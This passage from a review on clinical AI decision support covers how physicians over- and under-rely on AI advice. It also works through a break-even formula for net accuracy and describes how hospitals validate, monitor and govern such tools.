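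Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. No other type of explanation changed their accuracy as much in either case. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

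The physicians resisted the AI's answer less when they saw it before forming their own, and they deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, by contrast, answering first seemed to give little protection. The order may matter more when advice comes with written reasons, because a doctor who has already worked through a case has her own reasons to weigh against the software's. This is still a guess, because no single experiment has compared advice with and without written reasons.

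In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence was not a reliable guide to which of their answers were right.

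Citations might help clinicians catch mistakes by letting them read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a dermatology assistant called CORA in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches medical texts, then uses a language model to answer a question and cite the relevant passages. The model in this experiment was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

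Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, then gave a final answer. The researchers planted no errors, but CORA's own mistakes affected 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight. That rate is much closer to ordinary use than an error in half of cases.

Physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 right first answers that CORA contradicted, which is over-reliance of 35%. Their opinion of the citations made a large difference:

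| Physician's judgement of the citations | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Physicians who thought the citations supported CORA's answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Ordinary inconsistency explains little of this, because physicians changed only six of 473 right answers to wrong ones when CORA agreed with them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it does not.

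The citations may not have caused the switching. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant, contradictory or no evidence. The over-reliance figures also come from only 48 decisions. Over-reliance might be higher on a ward, because this study required physicians to assess every passage before answering and many doctors would skip that step.

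Clinicians often cannot tell afterwards whether a model's influence helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. A hospital could therefore use these ratings to identify students who had changed their minds, but not to determine whether the change had made them more accurate.

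Newer models would probably have made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with GPT-5 on a larger set of similar questions, it answered 93% correctly. They did not show those answers to physicians, so this test did not measure how many of the remaining errors physicians would have caught.

### Why seeing outcomes may not correct a false belief

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice can still learn from what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug,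 and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were uninformative because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

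| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 (105 physicians) | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the "lowly sensitive" label. At the recovery rates above, about five fewer patients would have recovered. In the second experiment, physicians mostly gave a useless drug to the patients the AI had favoured, and came to believe that the drug worked.

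Vinas and colleagues propose that several biases reinforce one another. Physicians first accept the AI's label by default, which is automation bias. They then give the drug mainly to patients they expect it to help, a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes. Many of these patients recover, so physicians repeatedly see treatment followed by recovery and overestimate what the drug contributed, an error psychologists call a *causal illusion*.

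This behaviour also deprives physicians of evidence, because they can't tell what a drug adds without seeing how patients do without it. Physicians who believe a drug works have good reason not to withhold it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to reveal a 20% recovery rate.

Lack of evidence does not fully explain why physicians overrated the drug. In the second experiment, the average physician left 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. That was enough to suggest that the drug did little, yet physicians still gave it an average rating of 47. Some physicians may have focused on the patients they treated and rated how often those patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped. In both experiments, ratings for the "highly sensitive"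 group were close to 70, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. But this would not explain why physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower in the "lowly sensitive" group, where treated patients recovered just as often.

Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57). This fits the proposed mechanism but does not prove it, since using the drug more may have strengthened their belief in it, or they may have used it more because they already believed in it. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, which is another reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire can predict who will follow wrong advice.

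Following the labels was also a sensible way to start, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the disease and had not been told that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the final ratings. The effect may have little to do with AI in particular, since the same team had earlier found it among lay people in a version of the task that did not attribute the labels to AI.

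Hospital doctors know far more about their patients than the physicians in the experiment did, but they see outcomes late, and those outcomes have many causes. The physicians in the experiment saw each result immediately, with nothing else to confuse them, and most still did not discover that the labels were wrong. A hospital that uses software to decide who should receive a treatment therefore cannot assume that its doctors will notice if it classifies patients wrongly.

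## Weighing the gain from right advice against the harm from wrong advice

Experiments show how much accuracy clinicians can lose when a decision support tool gives wrong advice, but the tool's right advice also corrects some of their mistakes. Whether the tool makes them more accurate overall depends on how often its advice is right (*p*), how many percentage points right advice adds to their accuracy (*g*, for gain), and how many points wrong advice takes away (*h*, for harm).

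Right advice arrives in a share *p* of cases and wrong advice in the remaining 1 − *p*, so:

*Net change in accuracy = p·g − (1 − p)·h*

The tool breaks even when the two terms are equal. Solving for *p* gives:

*Break-even p = h ÷ (g + h)*

In the earlier invented example, a radiologist read 100 scans, and the advice was right on 80 of them. She corrected 14 wrong answers among those 80, so *g* is 14/80, or 17.5 points. She abandoned five right answers among the 20 scans where the advice was wrong, so *h* is 5/20, or 25 points. The net change is 0.8 × 17.5 − 0.2 × 25, or 9 points, which matches her rise from 70 right answers to 79. Her break-even point is 25/(17.5 + 25), or about 59%. If she kept responding to advice in the same way, a tool that was right less often than that would make her less accurate.

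Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists and Hedman and colleagues' study of ear infections published enough counts for the same calculation.

| Readers | Advice right (*p*) | Gain (*g*) | Harm (*h*) | Net change | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented radiologist | 80% | 17.5 points | 25 points | +9 points | 59% |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 79% | 3.1 points | 7.1 points | +1 point | 69% |
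| Physicians and students (Hedman and colleagues) | 86% | 10.7 points | 16.7 points | +7 points | 61% |

The ear study's figures are rough, because it had no control group.

Each piece of wrong advice did more harm than each piece of right advice did good. One reason is that clinicians who are usually right have more right answers that wrong advice could change than wrong answers that right advice could correct. Suppose a more experienced colleague is right on 90% of scans unaided, and is as likely as the first radiologist to switch when the tool disagrees with her. Her *g* is only about 6 points and her *h* is about 32, so her break-even point is 85%. A tool that is right 80% of the time would lower her accuracy by about 2 points. Experts who resist wrong advice better than novices do will have a lower *h* than this.

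### Why the break-even point moves

The formula treats *g* and *h* as fixed, but clinicians change how they use a tool as they get to know it. Suppose the first radiologist comes to follow the advice every time. Her score rises from 79 to 80, but her break-even point also rises, from 59% to 70%, which is her own unaided accuracy. If a new scanner reduced the tool's accuracy to 60%, she would get 60 scans right, ten fewer than without the tool. With her old habits she would still have got about 70 right.

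Clinicians can also learn to use advice better if they find out which advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 papers from medicine and other fields, comparing people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two in studies that told participants the right answer after each case, and 0.17 below it in studies that did not. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 above with the right answers given, 0.31 below without).

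This evidence is tentative because only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback, and none varied it experimentally. Berger and colleagues argue that experiments without feedback underestimate what people and AI can achieve together. They may be right, but clinicians often learn the right answer late or never, so those experiments may be a fair guide to what happens on an ordinary ward.

The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the 14 errors that the radiologist corrected were all false alarms and the five she introduced were all missed cancers. If a missed cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm, the tool prevents 14 units of harm and causes 10, so it is still worth having. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad, the tool still prevents 14 units but causes 50, even though accuracy rises by the same 9 points.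 The harm caused equals the harm prevented when a missed cancer is 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) estimated how radiologists weigh false alarms against misses. The radiologists judged how likely a chest X-ray finding was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. At the median, they acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. This ratio could be very different for another disease, so a hospital needs to choose one for each tool before looking at the results.

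### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same clinicians

*Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 conference paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined studies of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. Participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was right about 80% of the time in most of the studies. The average gain in accuracy was 2 percentage points according to the abstract, but 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1) according to the results section.

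These clinicians changed their first answer 28% of the time when the AI disagreed with it. The published ratios imply that, after wrong advice, they abandoned roughly one right answer for every five they kept. After right advice, they kept nearly two wrong answers for every one they corrected. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that under-reliance is the more common and more consequential problem. However, recording a first answer may have encouraged under-reliance.

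The results for individual settings fit this conclusion. The knee radiologists deferred to the AI in only 13% of disagreements and gained about 1 point, whereas the spinal X-ray readers deferred in 44% and gained about 9 points. But the spinal X-ray result comes from only seven readers, who saw 12 images each. They also gained even though the AI was less accurate than they were. This is possible under the formula, which predicts that the hypothetical radiologist, who is right 70% of the time alone, would still gain about 2.6 points from a tool that was right 65% of the time.

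Cabitza and colleagues also report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, a case counted as a success only if the clinician became more confident, so clinicians did not necessarily misuse the advice in the other 72% of cases. If the invented radiologist followed the advice whenever it was right and kept her own answer whenever the advice was wrong, but her confidence never changed, she would score only 38%.

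A smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of a gain. It gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children each and asked them whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four children, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the suggestion was correct and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was incorrect.

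As in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the difference of 22.5 points combines the gain from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones. But this study also measured accuracy without the software, which was 66.7%, higher than with either correct or incorrect suggestions. Taken at face value, this means that correct suggestions did not help. Overall accuracy with the software was 57.1%, but the study was far too small to show that the software made people less accurate.

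Of the ten decisions made with incorrect suggestions, participants who had not finished their medical training made four and got them all wrong, while those who had finished made six and got four right. With correct suggestions, the trainees were right 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the trained clinicians. This could mean that trainees followed both correct and incorrect suggestions while trained clinicians discounted both, although one or two different answers would greatly change the results for incorrect suggestions. Participants were about equally confident whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

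### When clinicians discount a more accurate tool

Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of under-reliance. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without predictions from CheXpert, a model from 2019. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists provided the correct answers. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

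Seeing CheXpert's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They did not ignore the predictions: the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates with those of an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. In simplified form, their model is:

*log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (evidence from the radiologist's own reading)*

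An ideal reader gives their own reading and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, after allowing for any overlap between them. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten would therefore have multiplied them by only about 1.8.

Giving the AI too little weight reduces the gain, but by itself it cannot make a radiologist less accurate, because each change of mind is still in the right direction. Yet the radiologists did become less accurate when the AI's prediction was near the middle of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, which was treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps, and the same shadow on a lung could count twice.

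Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This conclusion depends on an old model and a single session of instruction, but a 2026 study from Munich shows that newer products have not clearly solved the problem.

Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model. In late 2023, they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, with half the physicians randomly assigned access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%.

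The trial did not record the physicians' answers before they consulted GPT-4, so it can't show whether they saw excellent advice and rejected it. Some may never have received the advice that earned 92%, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the tool at most once before. The 92% also comes from only three runs through six cases.

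Later trials have been more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions about five fictional patients. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT made separate assessments, and the GPT then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the GPT's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The GPT alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. The structured comparison may have helped clinicians use more of the GPT's advice than a blank chat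 window did, but no single trial has tested the two against each other.

These trials all used models that are now several generations old, so *p* would probably be higher today.

### Average effects across studies

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combined five randomised trials, published from 2021 to 2023, that compared clinicians with and without AI. The average improvement was 0.182 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical clinician with AI would do better than about 57% of clinicians without it.

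This result is fragile because, without the trial that had the largest effect, the estimate falls to 0.143 and is no longer statistically significant. The likely range for a new setting is −0.24 to 0.60, so a hospital could easily see no benefit or some harm. The review is also unclear about what it combined. It describes its largest trial, with 7,200 of the 12,657 participants, as a test of chest X-ray software, but the matching reference is to a trial about bleeding inside the skull.

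A much larger analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), compares people using AI with people alone and with the AI alone. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. Berger and colleagues later re-analysed the same papers.

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
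| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. For identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, clinicians are least able to supervise a tool on the tasks where they most need its help.

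The Munich study, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, is closer to ordinary hospital work. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had five radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI systems. They included patients in the order they came for an X-ray, so diseases were about as common as in the hospital's daily work. This avoids the main weakness of experiments that select hard or abnormal scans.

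None of the four systems consistently improved accuracy. In several pairings of radiologist and system, the radiologist became less accurate at finding fluid around the lungs and small lung nodules, because false alarms increased. Some of these false alarms might have been real findings, since the researchers judged accuracy against the original clinical reports, with CT results where available. A nodule that the original radiologist had missed would count as a false alarm unless a CT scan had found it.

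Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, which would save 10 to 28 minutes over 100 patients. The net-effect formula leaves out this benefit. A hospital with a long queue of unread X-rays might reasonably buy a system that saves time without improving accuracy, provided the hospital checks that false alarms do not use up the time saved. Four of the five also felt more confident with AI, but this is less clearly a benefit because their accuracy had not improved.

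### Whether a clinician's review still adds safety

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, physicians who step in to correct it are likely to make its performance worse. Their argument challenges most hospitals' assumption that a tool is safer when a clinician checks its advice.

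The invented radiologist shows how this can happen. Take the tool's answers as the starting point and treat her as the reviewer. She catches 9 of its 20 errors (45%) but overrules 10 of its 80 right answers (12.5%), so her review lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%. Review improves accuracy only if:

*share of errors caught ÷ share of right answers overruled > p ÷ (1 − p)*

If a tool is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to correct more errors than she introduces. The radiologist's ratio is 3.6, so she falls just short. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. At her current rates, she would catch about two of that tool's five errors and overrule about 12 of its 95 right answers. She would probably overrule this tool less often because it is more accurate, but she would also have fewer errors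 to practise on.

Emanuel and colleagues rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' results and on the finding that GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while physicians using it scored 76%. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their other evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. These models are already out of date, which strengthens the argument if newer ones are better. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

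Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. In a written case, someone has already gathered and organised the facts, whereas a real patient may leave out the symptom that matters. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check which evidence they chose, but it does not affect the arithmetic.

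The best argument for keeping the clinician is that people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. Combining the two also helped in Agarwal and colleagues' data, where CheXpert alone had an area under the curve of 0.85, while the best statistical combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own assessment reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, partly because they could read the patient's history.

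These results show that the clinician's opinion is valuable, but not that having clinicians review the AI's answer is a good way to use it. In the calculation that reached 0.88, a formula set the weight of each opinion. When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and weighed it themselves, their performance did not improve on average. A hospital might therefore get more from a clinician's independent assessment than from asking the clinician to approve the tool's answer.

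Defenders of review also question whether higher test scores lead to healthier patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan primary care clinics. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to a later randomised trial of the tool, which followed more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to ReachMD. Clinicians again made better decisions with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

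Failure was so rare in both groups that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The trial also compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool would have done better or worse on its own. It does support Ranji's warning that better decisions on paper may not change what happens to patients, and that warning applies as much to assisted clinicians as to autonomous AI.

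In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients may well feel this way, and a hospital could keep a clinician in charge for that reason alone, but their preference is not evidence that clinicians catch more errors than they introduce. Ranji calls for comparisons in real care that measure patients' outcomes, their experience and unintended harms. To settle the dispute over review, such a trial would need to compare patients whose clinicians can overrule the tool with patients for whom the tool decides alone.

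## How hospital governance affects trust and reliance

*Governance* is the people, rules and checks a hospital uses to approve, monitor and withdraw a tool and to assign responsibility for it. Clinicians can follow or overrule a tool's advice only after the hospital has decided to switch the tool on.

Hospital governance can affect both the advice clinicians receive and how they respond to it. When a hospital tests a tool and then adjusts or rejects it because it performs badly, its clinicians receive less wrong advice. Fewer patients are harmed, even if clinicians follow wrong advice as readily as before. Clinicians may also trust a tool more when the hospital has approved it, because they believe someone has checked it. That trust could make them less likely to reject right advice, but also less likely to notice wrong advice.

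### The steps of governance

US hospitals can draw on *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance covers policies, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. It does not explicitly call for an inventory of tools, a silent trial or a plan for withdrawal, but a hospital introducing a tool like the clot detector from the earlier examples would need all three.

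An *inventory* lists every tool in use, with its version, where it runs and which decisions it informs. Hospitals can easily overlook tools that come with software they already have. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 80% of US hospitals using predictive AI got some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records. The version matters because performance can change a great deal from one to the next, as it did with the Epic sepsis model.

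Each tool also needs a named owner, such as a stroke neurologist for the clot detector. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that at least one person with technical expertise lead the use of AI across the organisation, and that the hospital's board receive regular updates. In practice, 74% of the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' data said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the bank's models. This can work if each group has a distinct job, but otherwise each may assume that another has done the checking.

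The owner then arranges local validation, which tests the tool on the hospital's own past patients. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. They also advise checking for bias, such as worse performance in older patients if the developers trained the tool mainly on younger ones.

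A public primary care centre in Singapore used such testing to choose a setting for Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software that labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team lowered the threshold for an abnormal result from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the software would miss fewer abnormalities. At the new threshold, the software had 93.2% sensitivity and 71.7% specificity.

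In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. This can reveal problems that tests on old records may miss, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software too late to be useful. Epic's second sepsis model was evaluated this way at Tufts Medicine. The Singapore clinic instead had a testing period in which doctors could see the software's output while radiologists reported every X-ray as usual. This let doctors compare the two, but seeing the output could also influence their decisions, which a silent trial avoids.

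With these results, a committee can decide whether to approve the tool, and for which patients. It might approve the clot detector for the stroke centre, where 67% of flags would be right, but not for the emergency department, where only 27% would be. Staff training should then cover how often to expect a false flag and what the tool cannot detect. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend training specific to each role, but Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians suggested that training has limits.

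Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use, because patients, equipment and software all change. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and say that a vendor's update may call for an extra check. In an advisory on AI in heart and stroke care, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) also recommend monitoring in proportion to risk, and note that current practice varies considerably.

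A simple count can show that a tool needs checking. Between May and July 2025, the software in the Singapore clinic labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in testing, about 64% of the X-rays were truly abnormal. That would be surprising in primary care, where many chest X-rays show nothing clinically important, as Kuang and colleagues point out. The clinic's patients may have been sicker than expected, or the software may have had a higher rate of false alarms than in testing, which would fit the doctors' complaint that it "overcalled" abnormalities. Radiologists still read every X-ray, so the clinic could find out by comparing their reports with the software's labels.

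Staff also need a way to report errors. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating harm or near misses involving AI like any other patient safety event, and reporting them confidentially to an independent organisation so that other hospitals can learn from them. These reports will probably include more false alarms than missed cases, because missed cases are harder to notice.

Finally, the hospital needs a rule for withdrawing the tool, preferably written before launch. The hospital that abandoned its stroke detector after 27 days relied on radiologists' impressions. It would have had a better basis for the decision if it had agreed in advance how many false flags it would tolerate for each blockage found.

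Since June 2026, hospitals have been able to seek a voluntary AI governance certification from the Joint Commission. The standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). CHAI has published more detailed playbooks for hospitals that want to meet them. In July, the US hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification, in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026).

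The certification assesses the organisation, not its individual tools. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for finding an inaccurate sepsis score. Its current score could still be inaccurate, so staff would be wrong to take the certificate as proof that the score works.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Chang and colleagues used a 2024 national survey in which 71% of US hospitals said they used predictive AI within their electronic records. Those hospitals were asked how many of their models had been evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system.

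| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

In the survey, 82% of hospitals had evaluated at least one of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated at least one for bias, and 79% had monitored at least one. Very few said they had evaluated none. Far more did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model for bias, the nurses and doctors who use it probably don't either.

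Hospitals' testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias. Healthcare Dive reported similar figures, 61% and 44%, which people still quote.

Only 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. For bias, the figures were 31% and 62%.

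These numbers probably overstate how much hospitals know about their clinical tools. A hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the model at another site, but validations of Epic's second sepsis model showed large differences between sites. The survey also counted models for billing and scheduling, and it had no questions about the test results or whether the hospital had acted on them. About half of the hospitals contacted did not respond.

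The survey's questions about testing also didn't cover language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) reports that generative AI was more common than predictive AI in US hospitals by 2025, so the 2024 rates leave out much of the AI that clinicians now use.

### What clinicians say

The Singapore study gives the clearest account of how a hospital or clinic's backing can build trust. Kuang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the 31 eligible doctors, all of whom had used the chest X-ray software with patients. If the software labelled an X-ray normal, the doctor could act on the result straight away, and the radiologist's report followed by the next day. X-rays labelled abnormal went to the front of the radiologists' queue.

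Some doctors would accept the software only if their institution supported it. One said it seemed "more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it". Many assumed that the software had undergone rigorous validation and regulatory review. They were right, since Singapore's health regulator had approved it and the clinic had tested it. But doctors in a hospital that had skipped these checks could make the same assumption and be wrong.

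Other doctors wanted to see the evidence. One asked for the software's sensitivity and specificity, and for the standard it was tested against. Another was reassured to hear in a briefing that the sensitivity was high. Some objected that managers had introduced the software without explaining what problem it would solve.

The doctors also relied heavily on the radiologists, who would catch mistakes and share responsibility for them. They therefore trusted the whole arrangement more than the software, and might lose that trust if the clinic stopped sending every X-ray to a radiologist. They may also have been reluctant to criticise the programme, because a physician interviewed them at work and the colleague who oversaw the programme attended two of the sessions.

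Health professionals in Jordan also linked trust to local checks. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff from eight institutions. A senior cardiologist said he would not fully trust a tool until it had proved safe "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist explained that antibiotic resistance differs between Jordan and the United States, so a model trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug.

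A senior cancer nurse, by contrast, would trust a tool if the hospital said it was verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". Her position is reasonable, but it makes her trust only as well founded as the hospital's checks. If the hospital published poor local results but still approved the tool, the cardiologist might trust it less, while the nurse might continue to trust it.

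Local validation would not resolve every concern. A pharmacist in the study described software that recommended a standard dose without accounting for a patient's herbal medicines, which patients often do not mention. Testing the software on the hospital's own records would not reveal this problem if the records did not list the herbs. Many interviewees were also imagining future tools, so their answers show what they expect to need, not how they behave.

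Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients in Norway for *Is accuracy enough?*, a study of AI in clinical neurophysiology, which tests the function of nerves, muscles and the brain. Among staff, 78% trusted public healthcare providers to store and use health data properly for training AI, while 8% trusted commercial suppliers. Among patients, the figures were 86% and 11%. These answers concern data handling, and someone could distrust a company with patient records but still find its software accurate.

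In the survey, 61% of staff said they would trust an AI system more if its developers had trained it on Norwegian data, compared with 6% for data from outside Europe. Local training data may improve accuracy but does not guarantee it, and a foreign tool that passes local validation could be the better choice. Some staff also wrote that bad experiences with one AI system had reduced their trust in others. If this is common, a hospital that introduces a poor tool may make its staff more likely to reject correct advice from a good one later. The sample was small and probably more interested in AI than average, since only 11% of the patients invited took part.

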